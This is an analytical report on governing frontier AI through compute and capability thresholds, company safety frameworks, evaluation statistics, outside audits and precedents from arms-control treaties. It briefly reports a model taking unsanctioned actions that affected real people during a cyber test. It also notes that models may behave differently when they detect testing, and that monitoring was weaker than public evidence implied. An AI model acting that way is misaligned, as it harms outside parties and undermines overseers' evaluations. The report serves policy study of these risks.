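Defending a compute threshold as a filter that selects models for testing works reasonably well for general-purpose models. The filter doesn't cover a small model that recognises warships, which needs a separate rule, perhaps one on weapons. The defence also assumes that somebody tests the selected models. The EU requires this, and the Commission can check the results. California relies mostly on developers' own published accounts of how they assess risk. The strictest treaty proposals ban every model above the threshold without a testing step, so anyone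 who proposes a ban at 10²⁴ has to defend that number as a measure of danger, not just as a way to select models for testing.

### Who may change the number

Most of these problems would be manageable if governments could revise the threshold quickly, but they would first have to agree on whether to raise or lower it. Training is becoming more efficient, so a model trained with 10²⁵ operations in 2027 can do more than one trained with the same number in 2023, which is a reason to lower the threshold. However, training runs are also growing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the computation used for the most advanced models has doubled about every six months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models each year, including many that are no longer near the frontier, which is a reason to raise it.

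Existing laws lean towards raising the threshold. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary so that they "reflect the state of the art". California's definition is meant to apply to models "at the frontier", according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. These instructions make sense if new dangers appear first in the newest models, but much less sense for a danger such as help with a nerve agent, which does not become smaller because more capable models exist.

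Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission could make this change without new legislation. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and governments had urged an update and that tens of models would probably exceed the existing threshold within months, but that the Commission had still not committed to changing it. In California, legislators removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust who is covered. The Department of Technology may only recommend changes, starting with a report due on 1 January 2027, and the legislature has to vote on them.

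Setting a threshold would be harder in a treaty, because a fixed limit would preserve the lead of the countries already ahead. For some years, a ban at 10²⁶ operations would not affect a country still working towards 10²⁴, but a ban at 10²⁵ might keep it permanently behind rivals that had already passed that limit. It would have good reason to ask whether those rivals must delete their existing models. Lowering the limit later, as efficiency improved, would do the most harm to countries that were catching up, and they could fairly object that the danger had been tolerated while only the leaders posed it.

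Heim and Koessler think regulators may need to revise thresholds every couple of months, far faster than most treaties allow. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime decide by consensus, and they could not agree on a US proposal to loosen controls on large, slow drones, which the regime's 1987 limits covered along with missiles. In July 2020 the United States announced that it would no longer presume that exports of drones flying slower than 800 kilometres an hour should be refused. It could reinterpret the guidelines alone because they were not legally binding. A government bound by an AI treaty would have less freedom to do that, so before joining it would care much more about who could change the threshold and whether it could refuse a change.

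## Thresholds based on what a model can do

If a compute threshold only selects models for testing, governments also need a rule for which test results trigger a duty. Capability thresholds are meant to be that rule. Like the description of autonomous weapons that states accepted in Geneva, they concern what a system can do, so nobody has to judge its owner's motives. AI companies have written most existing capability thresholds, for their own models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies of this kind.

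### From a harm to a duty

Suppose a developer worries that its model could help someone start an epidemic. Its staff first decide how bad the harm must be to count, and then work out what prevents people from causing it today. An amateur may find a published method but fail in the laboratory because nobody experienced can explain what went wrong. If that is the main obstacle, the model's ability to troubleshoot laboratory work is what matters, and that is much narrower than knowledge of biology in general.

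The next step is to design a test. Testers can't ask volunteers to make a real pathogen, so they may instead ask the model expert questions or have specialists grade its plans. They may also run an uplift trial, in which one group of novices attempts a harmless task using only the internet and another group also has the model. The developer then sets a cut-off, such as the second group succeeding twice as often as the first. Finally, it specifies what it must do if the model reaches that cut-off, such as block certain requests, protect the model from theft or delay its release.

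A mistake early in this sequence affects every later step. If amateurs fail mainly because they can't buy the equipment, a model could exceed the cut-off and add little danger. If the harmless task leaves out the hardest part of the real one, the trial could make a fairly safe model look dangerous.

Cyber tests can be more realistic, because testers can build a simulated network and let the model attack it. The usual format is "capture the flag", in which the model has to retrieve a protected piece of data. But realistic tests can be dangerous themselves. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 such a challenge with internet access deliberately enabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.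 AISI no longer enables internet access by default, which makes its tests safer but probably less informative about what a model could do to a real network.

### The biological thresholds of three companies

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon that could do catastrophic damage and then use it. The higher one concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists.

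OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices with some relevant training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process through connected equipment without human involvement.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, sets its main threshold at the point where a model's help to "low to medium resourced actors" results in additional expected harm "at severe scale". A lower level covers attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

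All three companies worry about amateurs with a biological weapon, but they would have to measure different things. Anthropic and OpenAI ask how much the model helps a certain kind of person. Google asks about expected harm, which is the probability of an attack multiplied by its consequences. Suppose an attack would kill a million people, and a model raised the yearly chance of it from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The model would add 100 expected deaths a year. An uplift trial can help with this estimate, but it can't show how many people want to carry out such an attack.

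None of the three frameworks fixes a test and a pass mark in advance. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Until October 2024, it relied on tests chosen beforehand. It stopped because its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one, and because fixed tests might miss new risks or trigger too early. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, criticizes OpenAI's document for containing almost nothing about its tests.

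Google uses "alert thresholds", meant to warn it before a model reaches a capability threshold. They may draw on test results, expert opinion and other information. If a model sets off an alert but Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the capability threshold, it may change the alert threshold. That is reasonable after a false alarm, but a company in a hurry to release a model could do the same to delay a justified alarm.

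A company can work with this flexibility because it writes the threshold, chooses the test and decides what the result means. Governments writing a treaty would have to negotiate each of these separately. They might quickly agree that no model should "significantly help" a poisoner, but still disagree about how to test for that and which results would count as significant help.

### The cyber thresholds

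OpenAI's "High" level for cyber attacks covers a model that removes existing limits on the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the search for serious security flaws and their exploitation. The "Critical" level covers a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. Google again uses expected harm, and sets its threshold at sufficient help with "high impact cyber attacks". The table of thresholds in Anthropic's policy has no row for cyber attacks, although the company tests for this ability and builds safeguards against it into its general-release models.

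| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main biological threshold | Significant help for people with a basic technical background | Meaningful help for novices in creating known threats | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale |
| Baseline for measuring help | AI models of 2023, for new weapons | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
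| Main cyber threshold | None in the policy's table | Automating attacks on defended targets, or finding and exploiting serious flaws | Help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm at severe scale |
| Duty at the threshold | Filters on dangerous requests, access controls and security against theft | Safeguards before release; at "Critical", during development too | Safeguards, a written safety case and internal approval before outside release |

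OpenAI came close to applying its highest cyber level, Critical, in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. This is a cautious way to use a threshold, because the company did not wait for proof that Astra had crossed it. It was less clear what OpenAI was then required to do, since the commentary on its framework had pointed out that the company had yet to work out its response to Critical models.

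One important duty has also weakened. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a list of measures it would take regardless of what other companies did and a more demanding list it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the ones with the weakest protections would set the pace. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the critic Nathan Calvin accused the company of abandoning its commitment to slow down or stop, and that its chief executive Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

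Google makes a similar allowance. When it decides whether to release a model that has crossed a misuse threshold, it may consider whether a rival's public model has the same ability and weaker safeguards, in which case releasing its model would add little risk. This makes sense for one company, but if every company reasons this way, the first careless release lowers the standard for all of them. Both companies say that some of their protections will work only if the whole industry adopts them, which is a fairly good argument for setting the thresholds in a treaty.

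The companies also keep their own definitions separate from legal ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal requirements, explains that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law. Anthropic likewise handles statutory definitions in separate documents. A model could therefore fall below a developer's own threshold but meet a legal definition, or the reverse.

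### Baselines, effort and safeguards

The word "help" always implies a comparison. Suppose novices succeed at a harmless laboratory task 10 per cent of the time with the internet alone, 20 per cent with the best AI models of 2023, and 30 per cent with a new model. The new model triples their success compared with a world without generative AI, which is Google's baseline, and raises it by half compared with the 2023 models, which are the baseline Anthropic uses for new weapons. If the duty applies once success doubles, it covers the new model only on Google's baseline.

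A baseline that moved every year would be worse than a fixed one. If each new model raised the success rate by 30 per cent over the last one, no single model would double it, but after five models the rate would have almost quadrupled. But a baseline fixed in 2021 becomes less realistic as free models improve, because people would still have those models if one new model were restricted.

The result also depends on whether testers give the model tools, more time, extra training or repeated attempts. If a model solves a hacking task one time in five, a tester who allows a single attempt will usually record a failure. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can easily check whether an attempt worked than to someone preparing a toxin, who may have materials for only one attempt.

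Anthropic's policy once contained specific rules on how much effort testers should put into drawing out a model's abilities, such as spending 1 per cent of the model's computation on it. The company replaced them in 2024 with a general requirement to match the effort expected of attackers, because it found that specific methods went out of date. Google admits that other people may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own risk assessors do. A treaty would probably need to set a minimum level of effort, because otherwise a government could keep a model below the threshold by testing it badly.

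Testers must also decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. A test with safeguards measures roughly what an ordinary customer can obtain, while a test without them measures what someone could obtain by stealing the model or getting around the safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) notes that cyber evaluations normally run without the safeguards on released models. Testing this way seems right for deciding whether a model has a dangerous ability. If safeguards count towards the result, everyone has to trust that they work, and they sometimes don't. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's latest assessment, points out a gap in one of its chemical and biological safeguards that lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it.

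A model may also behave differently when it detects that someone is testing it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this possibility among the limitations of its analysis.

### Two evaluators and a 50 per cent cut-off

Suppose a treaty applies a duty to any model that can complete at least half of a certain class of hacking tasks. Two evaluators each give the same model 40 tasks from that class. The first counts 17 successes (42.5 per cent) and reports the model as below the threshold. The second counts 23 (57.5 per cent) and reports it as above.

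Forty tasks are only a sample of everything an attacker might try, so both figures are uncertain. The usual approximate 95 per cent interval for a success rate p measured on n tasks is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For the first evaluator, the term after the plus-or-minus sign is 1.96 × √(0.425 × 0.575 / 40), or about 0.153, so the interval runs from 27.2 to 57.8 per cent. For the second evaluator, it runs from 42.2 to 72.8 per cent. Both intervals contain 50 per cent, so neither evaluator has shown whether the model is above or below that threshold. The 15-point gap between their results could also be due to chance.

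Whether the duty applies depends on who has to prove what. If regulators only compare the score with 50 per cent, the duty applies after the second test but not after the first. If a developer must show that its model is below the line, the whole interval has to be under 50 per cent, and neither result meets that standard. If a regulator must show that the model is above the line, neither result is enough for that either. By this formula, neither side could prove its case with any score from 15 to 25 successes. OpenAI put the burden of proof on itself when it reported that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. Governments that wanted to protect their own companies would presumably prefer to put it on the regulator.

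Using more tasks would narrow the confidence interval. If the second evaluator still had a success rate of 57.5 per cent after about 170 tasks, the whole interval would be above 50 per cent. But the formula assumes that the tasks are independent and represent the danger fairly, and a larger sample doesn't fix a bad choice of tasks. If one evaluator allowed one attempt per task and the other allowed ten, their results could differ however many tasks they used. They would first have to agree on which test better reflected what a real attacker would do.

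Tests can also become too easy. According to the blog on Anthropic's August report, the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that its models scored too high for the tests to measure differences between them. The company then has to rely more on expert judgement to assess its most capable models.

### What outside assessors can see

METR's reviews of several Anthropic risk assessments show how much outside reviewers depend on the developer. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review.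 It removed nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions, making only minor changes after its feedback.

METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It thought the report was nowhere near sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also suggested to METR that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. Someone who read only the public version could therefore have formed too favourable a view, and METR knew this only because Anthropic had shown it the rest.

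In October 2026 Anthropic expanded METR's access and began letting six METR staff use its internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors do, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The article's headline adds that Anthropic has no veto over publication of the risk analysis. But Anthropic could still redact confidential material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the material could speed up other developers.

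Even people who had seen the evidence did not always know how to interpret it. METR reported that much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. On a related question, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

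That threshold has an unusually exact definition. A model crosses it if, for example, AI capabilities advance as much in one year as they normally would in two, and it is plausible that automation is largely responsible. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computation three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. Doubled progress would mean something like an 81-fold gain in a year. But deciding whether automation is largely responsible still requires judgement, because nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without it. Anthropic revised the definition in April and July 2026 and wrote that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

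Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and it is too close to the company socially. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers with a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships there, but Anthropic chooses the reviewers, with the approval of a trust that oversees it. The policy requires a full outside review if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and either the company or the trust judges that the public report omits important information. The trust can also request a review in other cases, though that review may be private.

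Gyges is right that METR can't act as a regulator, but its reviews have still had some effect. METR (2026) found in May that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it published a second version of its review covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a deeper problem with relying on auditors, one that placing inspectors inside companies would not solve. She points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough for anyone to verify.

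### Red lines and joint tests

Some scientists and campaigners want governments to set common limits instead. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers proposed that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or be able to carry out seriously damaging cyber attacks by itself. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures and 70 organisations signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. Governments have not done so, with less than four weeks left.

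The call did not specify the limits, but its organisers, including the non-profit The Future Society, suggested examples. Some concern uses, such as mass surveillance or letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Others concern abilities, such as copying itself without human control. A ban on certain uses would be easier to state, because nobody has to measure how capable the system is, but it would apply directly to armies and police forces. A ban on abilities needs a cut-off, and the word "substantially" in the Beijing statement leaves that cut-off as vague as "significantly" does in Anthropic's policy.

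Government institutes have started to compare ways of measuring what models can do. Late in 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested two models, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched a network of such institutes, which did not include China. In the network's first joint exercise, members tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. A later exercise covered AI agents and included cyber tasks.

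These exercises can reveal why two laboratories get different scores, which the evaluators with 17 and 23 successes would need to know. But they were fairly easy to agree on, because none could lead to a ban on anyone's model and the first used an open model that every member could download. Members have not had to hand an unreleased model to a rival government's testers.

Britain's AISI set a more encouraging precedent when it tested Mythos 5, an American company's model, with its cyber safeguards off. But Britain and the United States are close allies, and the test depended on the company's cooperation. A Chinese institute would probably not get the same access.

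### Which disputes evidence can settle

A capability threshold removes the argument about motive from the definition but leaves disputes over measurement, access, where to set the threshold, and exemptions. Evidence can help resolve some of these disputes much more than others.

Evidence helps most with disagreements about measurement. If the two evaluators exchanged tasks, agreed on the number of attempts and ran the test again, they would probably disagree less. OpenAI changed its assessment of Astra within days of seeing new results, although a less alarming conclusion would have been more convenient commercially. But no experiment could bring delegates closer to agreeing on whether a man who throws a grenade at an occupying army is a terrorist. Even for measurement, evidence is likely to help more with hacking tasks than with loss of control, where Cotra is right that the methods are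 still immature.

Access is a harder problem, because it determines who sees the evidence. Anthropic withheld material from the public to avoid helping its competitors, and a government would have the same reason to withhold material from a military rival. The tests can also be sensitive. A good set of questions about biological weapons shows which steps are difficult, and a developer that obtained the questions could train its model to fail them. Governments could reasonably refuse to share either the model or the questions, and then nobody could check anyone else's score. The terrorism negotiators did not have this problem, because although they disagreed about what to call most attacks, they knew the facts well enough.

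Governments can agree on the evidence and still disagree about where to set a threshold. Suppose two governments accept that a model would raise an amateur's chance of making a dangerous pathogen from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. One has a large drug industry and expects new medicines from the same model, while the other has few hospitals and expects mainly the risk. Their dispute would be about risks and benefits, though, which governments can bargain over more easily than whether a cause is just. They could also revise the threshold as results came in, as companies have already done. Anthropic's first policy required stricter safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive independently, but in 2024 the company decided that the level of ability it had chosen did not justify them.

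Evidence is least useful in negotiating exemptions. A better test won't persuade a government to give up a model that its cyber unit wants. It may even make the government more reluctant, because a high score on an attack test also gives an army a reason to acquire the model. Exemptions could therefore make a cyber threshold as hard to agree on as the exclusion clause in the terrorism convention. A biological threshold should be easier, since states have already renounced biological weapons.

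Governments would still want their own defensive laboratories to have access, much as Anthropic lets trusted users bypass some of its filters. Licensing those laboratories would again require judging motives, though on a smaller scale, and inspectors could at least visit them. For cyber attacks, the trusted users would include intelligence agencies and armies, which do legitimate defensive work but also attack other countries' networks. Each government would want its own agencies among the trusted users and would have good reasons to object to some of the others.

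## How other treaties got past disputed definitions

Governments have disputed how to define genocide, aggression, chemical weapons, landmines and the arms trade, and in each case they still agreed on a text. Someone who studied only the terrorism talks would probably miss this and conclude that a disputed definition stops a treaty. The successful cases are also a biased sample, so they can't show how often a method works. They do show how the drafters got round a dispute and what they gave up to do it.

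### Genocide without political groups

In December 1946 the UN General Assembly condemned genocide in a resolution that mentioned the destruction of "racial, religious, political and other groups". Its legal committee negotiated a convention against genocide in the autumn of 1948. The draft protected political groups, and in October the committee voted to keep them. The Soviet Union, Iran, Egypt and several Latin American governments objected. They argued that political groups were too changeable to define, and that governments facing rebellions would not join a treaty that let others accuse them of genocide. On 29 November the committee reopened the question and removed political groups by 22 votes to 6, with 12 abstentions. The United States had wanted to include them but gave way so that more countries would ratify the convention. The Assembly adopted it unanimously on 9 December.

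The Genocide Convention covers killing and four other listed acts, if the aim is to destroy all or part of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. No government wanted to reserve a right to do that, so governments accepted terms they have refused for terrorism. The convention requires them to punish rulers and officials as well as private individuals, makes no exception for armies, and bars them from refusing extradition on the ground that the crime was political. The drafters avoided a fight over whom to exempt by narrowing what the crime covered.

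The groups left out of the definition of genocide went without the treaty's protection. Between 1975 and 1979 the Khmer Rouge killed or starved well over a million Cambodians, many of them as supposed political or class enemies. When a UN-backed tribunal convicted two surviving leaders of genocide in 2018, the verdicts concerned the Vietnamese and Cham minorities. The judges treated the killing of the Khmer majority as crimes against humanity, which carried the same maximum sentence but still have no general treaty of their own. Governments have never widened the definition of genocide, and in 1998 they copied it into the statute of the International Criminal Court.

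An AI treaty could use the same method by covering only the dangers that no government will defend. Help with biological weapons is the obvious candidate, and models that spread copies of themselves beyond anyone's control may be another. The treaty could then apply to everyone, including armies and intelligence agencies. Offensive hacking would probably have to stay out because many governments want that ability, so other laws would have to deal with the criminals who used an AI agent to lock a hospital's records. Hacking could then stay out for decades, as political groups have stayed out of the genocide definition for 78 years.

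### A definition of aggression with limits on who can be tried

The UN General Assembly adopted a definition of aggression without a vote in December 1974, after governments had argued about the subject since the 1920s. The definition covers armed force by one state against the sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence of another, and lists examples such as invasion, bombardment and blockade. Article 7 preserves the right of peoples under "colonial and racist regimes" or other alien domination to struggle for self-determination and to receive support, in words much like those that divided the terrorism negotiators in 2005. Governments could accept this wording in 1974 because the definition only guided the Security Council, which may disregard it and where five countries have a veto.

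The members of the International Criminal Court agreed on a criminal version of the definition of aggression in Kampala in June 2010. It applies only to people who control or direct a state's political or military action, and only if the attack is a "manifest" violation of the UN Charter. The members also restricted whom the court could try. If a member state or the prosecutor starts the case, the court cannot try nationals of a country that has not joined it, or anyone for aggression on such a country's territory. Members could also opt out. In 2017 they agreed to exempt nationals of members that had not ratified the new rules. These restrictions do not apply when the Security Council refers a case, but any permanent member can veto a referral.

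Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is the kind of act the definition describes. The court can prosecute Russians for war crimes in Ukraine, but not for aggression, because Russia never joined and would veto a referral. In June 2025 Ukraine and the Council of Europe agreed to set up a separate tribunal for the crime. Because of the work done in Kampala, that tribunal did not need to invent a definition.

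Governments could likewise agree on what a dangerous model is while allowing inspections only in countries that separately accept them. Many would sign, including some that owned such models. But the governments most likely to break the rule could endorse the definition and refuse inspections, a weakness that is plain from the Ukrainian case. The autonomous weapons description adopted in Geneva has a milder form of this weakness.

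### Chemical lists in an annex

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons in its main text but lists chemicals in an annex that is easier to change. Under Article XV, an amendment to the main text needs votes from a majority of all parties, with none against, and every party that voted for it must then ratify it. Changes to the chemical lists need no ratification and bind all parties.

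Parties first used the simpler procedure for Novichoks, a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. In March 2018 somebody used one in Salisbury, England, against a former Russian double agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The agent was not on the convention's lists, so the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals. The dates below come mostly from the decision, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention.

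| Step | Time allowed | The Novichok proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A party submits a change | None set | 16 October 2018 |
| The organisation's head evaluates it | 60 days | 14 December 2018 |
| The Executive Council, a smaller group of members, recommends adoption or rejection | 90 days | Adoption, 14 January 2019 |
| The recommendation passes if no party objects | 90 days | One party objected |
| After an objection, all the parties decide at their next conference | None set | Adopted 27 November 2019 |
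| The change takes effect | 180 days after notification, unless the parties choose another period | 7 June 2020 |

An objection delays a change but cannot block it, because the conference may decide by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. The conference did not need a vote in this case. According to Business Recorder's *Watchdog bans UK attack poison in historic first* (2019), an Agence France-Presse report, Russia put forward its own list of similar chemicals, which it said the United States had developed. The two sides bargained for months and then accepted both proposals. Even a technical list led Russia and the West to argue about blame, but they could settle the argument by trading concessions.

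For AI, the main text could prohibit or restrict models that give substantial help with mass killing, and an annex could specify the evaluations, the pass marks and any compute threshold. A technical body would propose revisions, which would take effect unless a party objected, and a two-thirds vote would settle contested ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable would be too slow. Even an uncontested change can take about a year, and the Novichok change took almost twenty months. In that time, the computation needed for a given ability would fall by more than four-fifths at the rate of improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated. Drafters could cut each period to a month, but small governments would then have little time to study a proposal.

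Governments could leave the chemical lists to a simple procedure because the general purpose criterion, not the lists, decides what is a weapon, and it already covered Novichoks. In an AI treaty, though, a number in the annex might decide whether a company could train its next model. Governments with leading developers would be unlikely to let two-thirds of the other parties set that number. They might accept a double majority, such as two-thirds of all parties plus most of the countries where such models are trained. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has had a similar rule since 1990, requiring majorities among both developing and developed countries when consensus fails. Such a rule protects the important producers, but it also gives them a collective veto over any tightening.

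Outvoting objectors can damage a treaty in other ways. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted to let it name those responsible for chemical attacks. CBW Events, which reports on the convention's meetings, noted that the vote did political damage and that the dispute carried over into the budget. Russia was still opposing the budget in November 2019 because it included money for the investigators.

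### A framework treaty and later protocols

Governments that cannot agree on limits can adopt a framework treaty first. It states an aim, sets up regular meetings and leaves specific duties to protocols, each of which needs its own ratifications. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for AI and calls for a protocol on safety and security as soon as possible. That protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers. Low-risk systems would need no international rules, and riskier ones would need licences based on common standards. Only a joint international laboratory could develop very risky models, and nobody could develop systems that posed an extreme risk to humanity until adequate protections existed. The plan lists a possible protocol on military AI separately, which might let the safety talks begin before governments settle the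 military exemption.

The ozone treaties are the best precedent. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised to cooperate and take "appropriate measures" but accepted no cuts. Two months later British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 listed eight chemicals and set dates for reducing them. Its parties can use the voting rule described above to tighten the cuts for a listed chemical without new ratifications. They have done so repeatedly. Every UN member has now joined the protocol.

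The 1992 climate convention was less successful. It aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but does not define "dangerous." Governments did not formally adopt a figure, two degrees of warming, until 2010. By then they had negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States never ratified. The convention kept governments negotiating while emissions rose, and nobody could prove that any particular country had broken the convention's central promise.

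Like the ozone-depleting gases, advanced AI has few producers. But chemical companies could sell substitutes for the banned gases, and there is no substitute for a more capable model. A framework treaty that left "extreme risk" undefined could easily follow the climate pattern. Scholefield and colleagues cite a sensible recommendation from the legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas to list the intended protocols at the start, with deadlines for negotiating them. Deadlines cannot force agreement, but they make a lack of progress harder to hide.

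### Leaving the consensus forum

All these methods require governments to agree on something. When they cannot, a majority can go ahead without the objectors, as supporters of the landmine ban and the Arms Trade Treaty did.

In May 1996 a conference in Geneva tightened the existing rules on landmines but did not ban them, because it needed consensus. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a meeting in Ottawa by inviting governments to return within fourteen months to sign a ban. Austria drafted a text, and only governments that supported a ban took full part in the talks. At the final conference in Oslo, in September 1997, disputes could be settled by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, a longer delay before the ban took effect, and permission to keep mines that protected its anti-tank mines. The conference refused. About 120 governments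 signed the treaty that December, but the United States did not.

Leaving Geneva also let supporters improve the definition. The 1996 rules covered a mine "primarily designed" to explode when a person came near, so an army could argue that its mine had another main purpose. The Ottawa treaty dropped "primarily", but its supporters conceded an exemption for anti-tank mines fitted with devices that explode when somebody tampers with them.

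The Arms Trade Treaty was negotiated under a consensus rule until 28 March 2013, the last day of the final conference, when Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text. Among other complaints, Syria said the treaty did not stop arms reaching terrorist groups, and Iran wanted a ban on supplying aggressors. Other governments took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The vote opened the treaty for signature but did not bind any state. The treaty needed 50 ratifications and entered into force in December 2014. Its drafters had used the categories of an existing UN register, such as battle tanks and warships, and added small arms, so they did not have to invent a definition of arms. An AI treaty could also borrow its categories if governments first agreed on common ones for reporting incidents.

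Supporters of an AI treaty could use either route. The General Assembly is quicker once a text exists and gives every government a vote, while a separate conference lets committed governments write the text themselves. In both cases the objectors stay outside the treaty. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined the landmine ban, and five members on or near Russia's border (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) left it between December 2025 and February 2026. The United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify it.

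### Two draft AI treaties

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book in 2025 arguing that anyone who builds a superhuman AI with present methods will cause human extinction. *Article II* of the accompanying model treaty, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, defines artificial superintelligence as AI whose superhuman abilities mean it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". *Article I* forbids the parties to develop such AI or to permit work that materially advances towards it.

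The definition cannot be tested directly, because the only conclusive test would kill the testers. The drafters therefore require the parties to presume that anyone who develops AI without permission from the treaty's agency and breaks its limits on training was aiming for superintelligence. This spares the agency from having to prove intent, the element that makes terrorism so hard to define. In practice the treaty relies mostly on physical measures such as computing power. Its rules on "covered" groups of chips apply to any group with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running for a year at 40 per cent of their top speed, 16 such chips would perform about 2 × 10²³ operations, a fiftieth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

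The presumption is convenient but blunt. Suppose a university exceeds a training limit without permission while building a model of protein structures. Even if nobody believes the university wants to build a superintelligence, Article II requires the parties to assume it does and provides no way to rebut the assumption. A developer in the EU can at least argue that a model above the compute threshold is not among the most capable. Supporters could reply that the treaty would forbid the university's training run anyway, and that a rule that allowed excuses would fail against a government determined to cheat.

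The agency would still have to use judgement. *Article IV* lets it monitor permitted training and order a pause if it sees "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", and leaves the details of monitoring to an annex. The parties would be trusting the agency's officials to decide what was worrisome. The Security Council similarly left each government to decide what counted as terrorism, but here a single body would decide for everyone.

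The treaty's most ambitious provisions concern countries that have not joined. Its parties must assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent superintelligence there. *Article XII* adds that the parties will not treat such "Protective Actions" as aggression if they meet its conditions. That promise binds only the parties. If one of them bombed a data centre in a country outside the treaty, that country could cite the 1974 definition, which lists bombardment of another state's territory as an act of aggression. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) make a related proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think the proposal would be technically sufficient today but that advances in AI could weaken it, and they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

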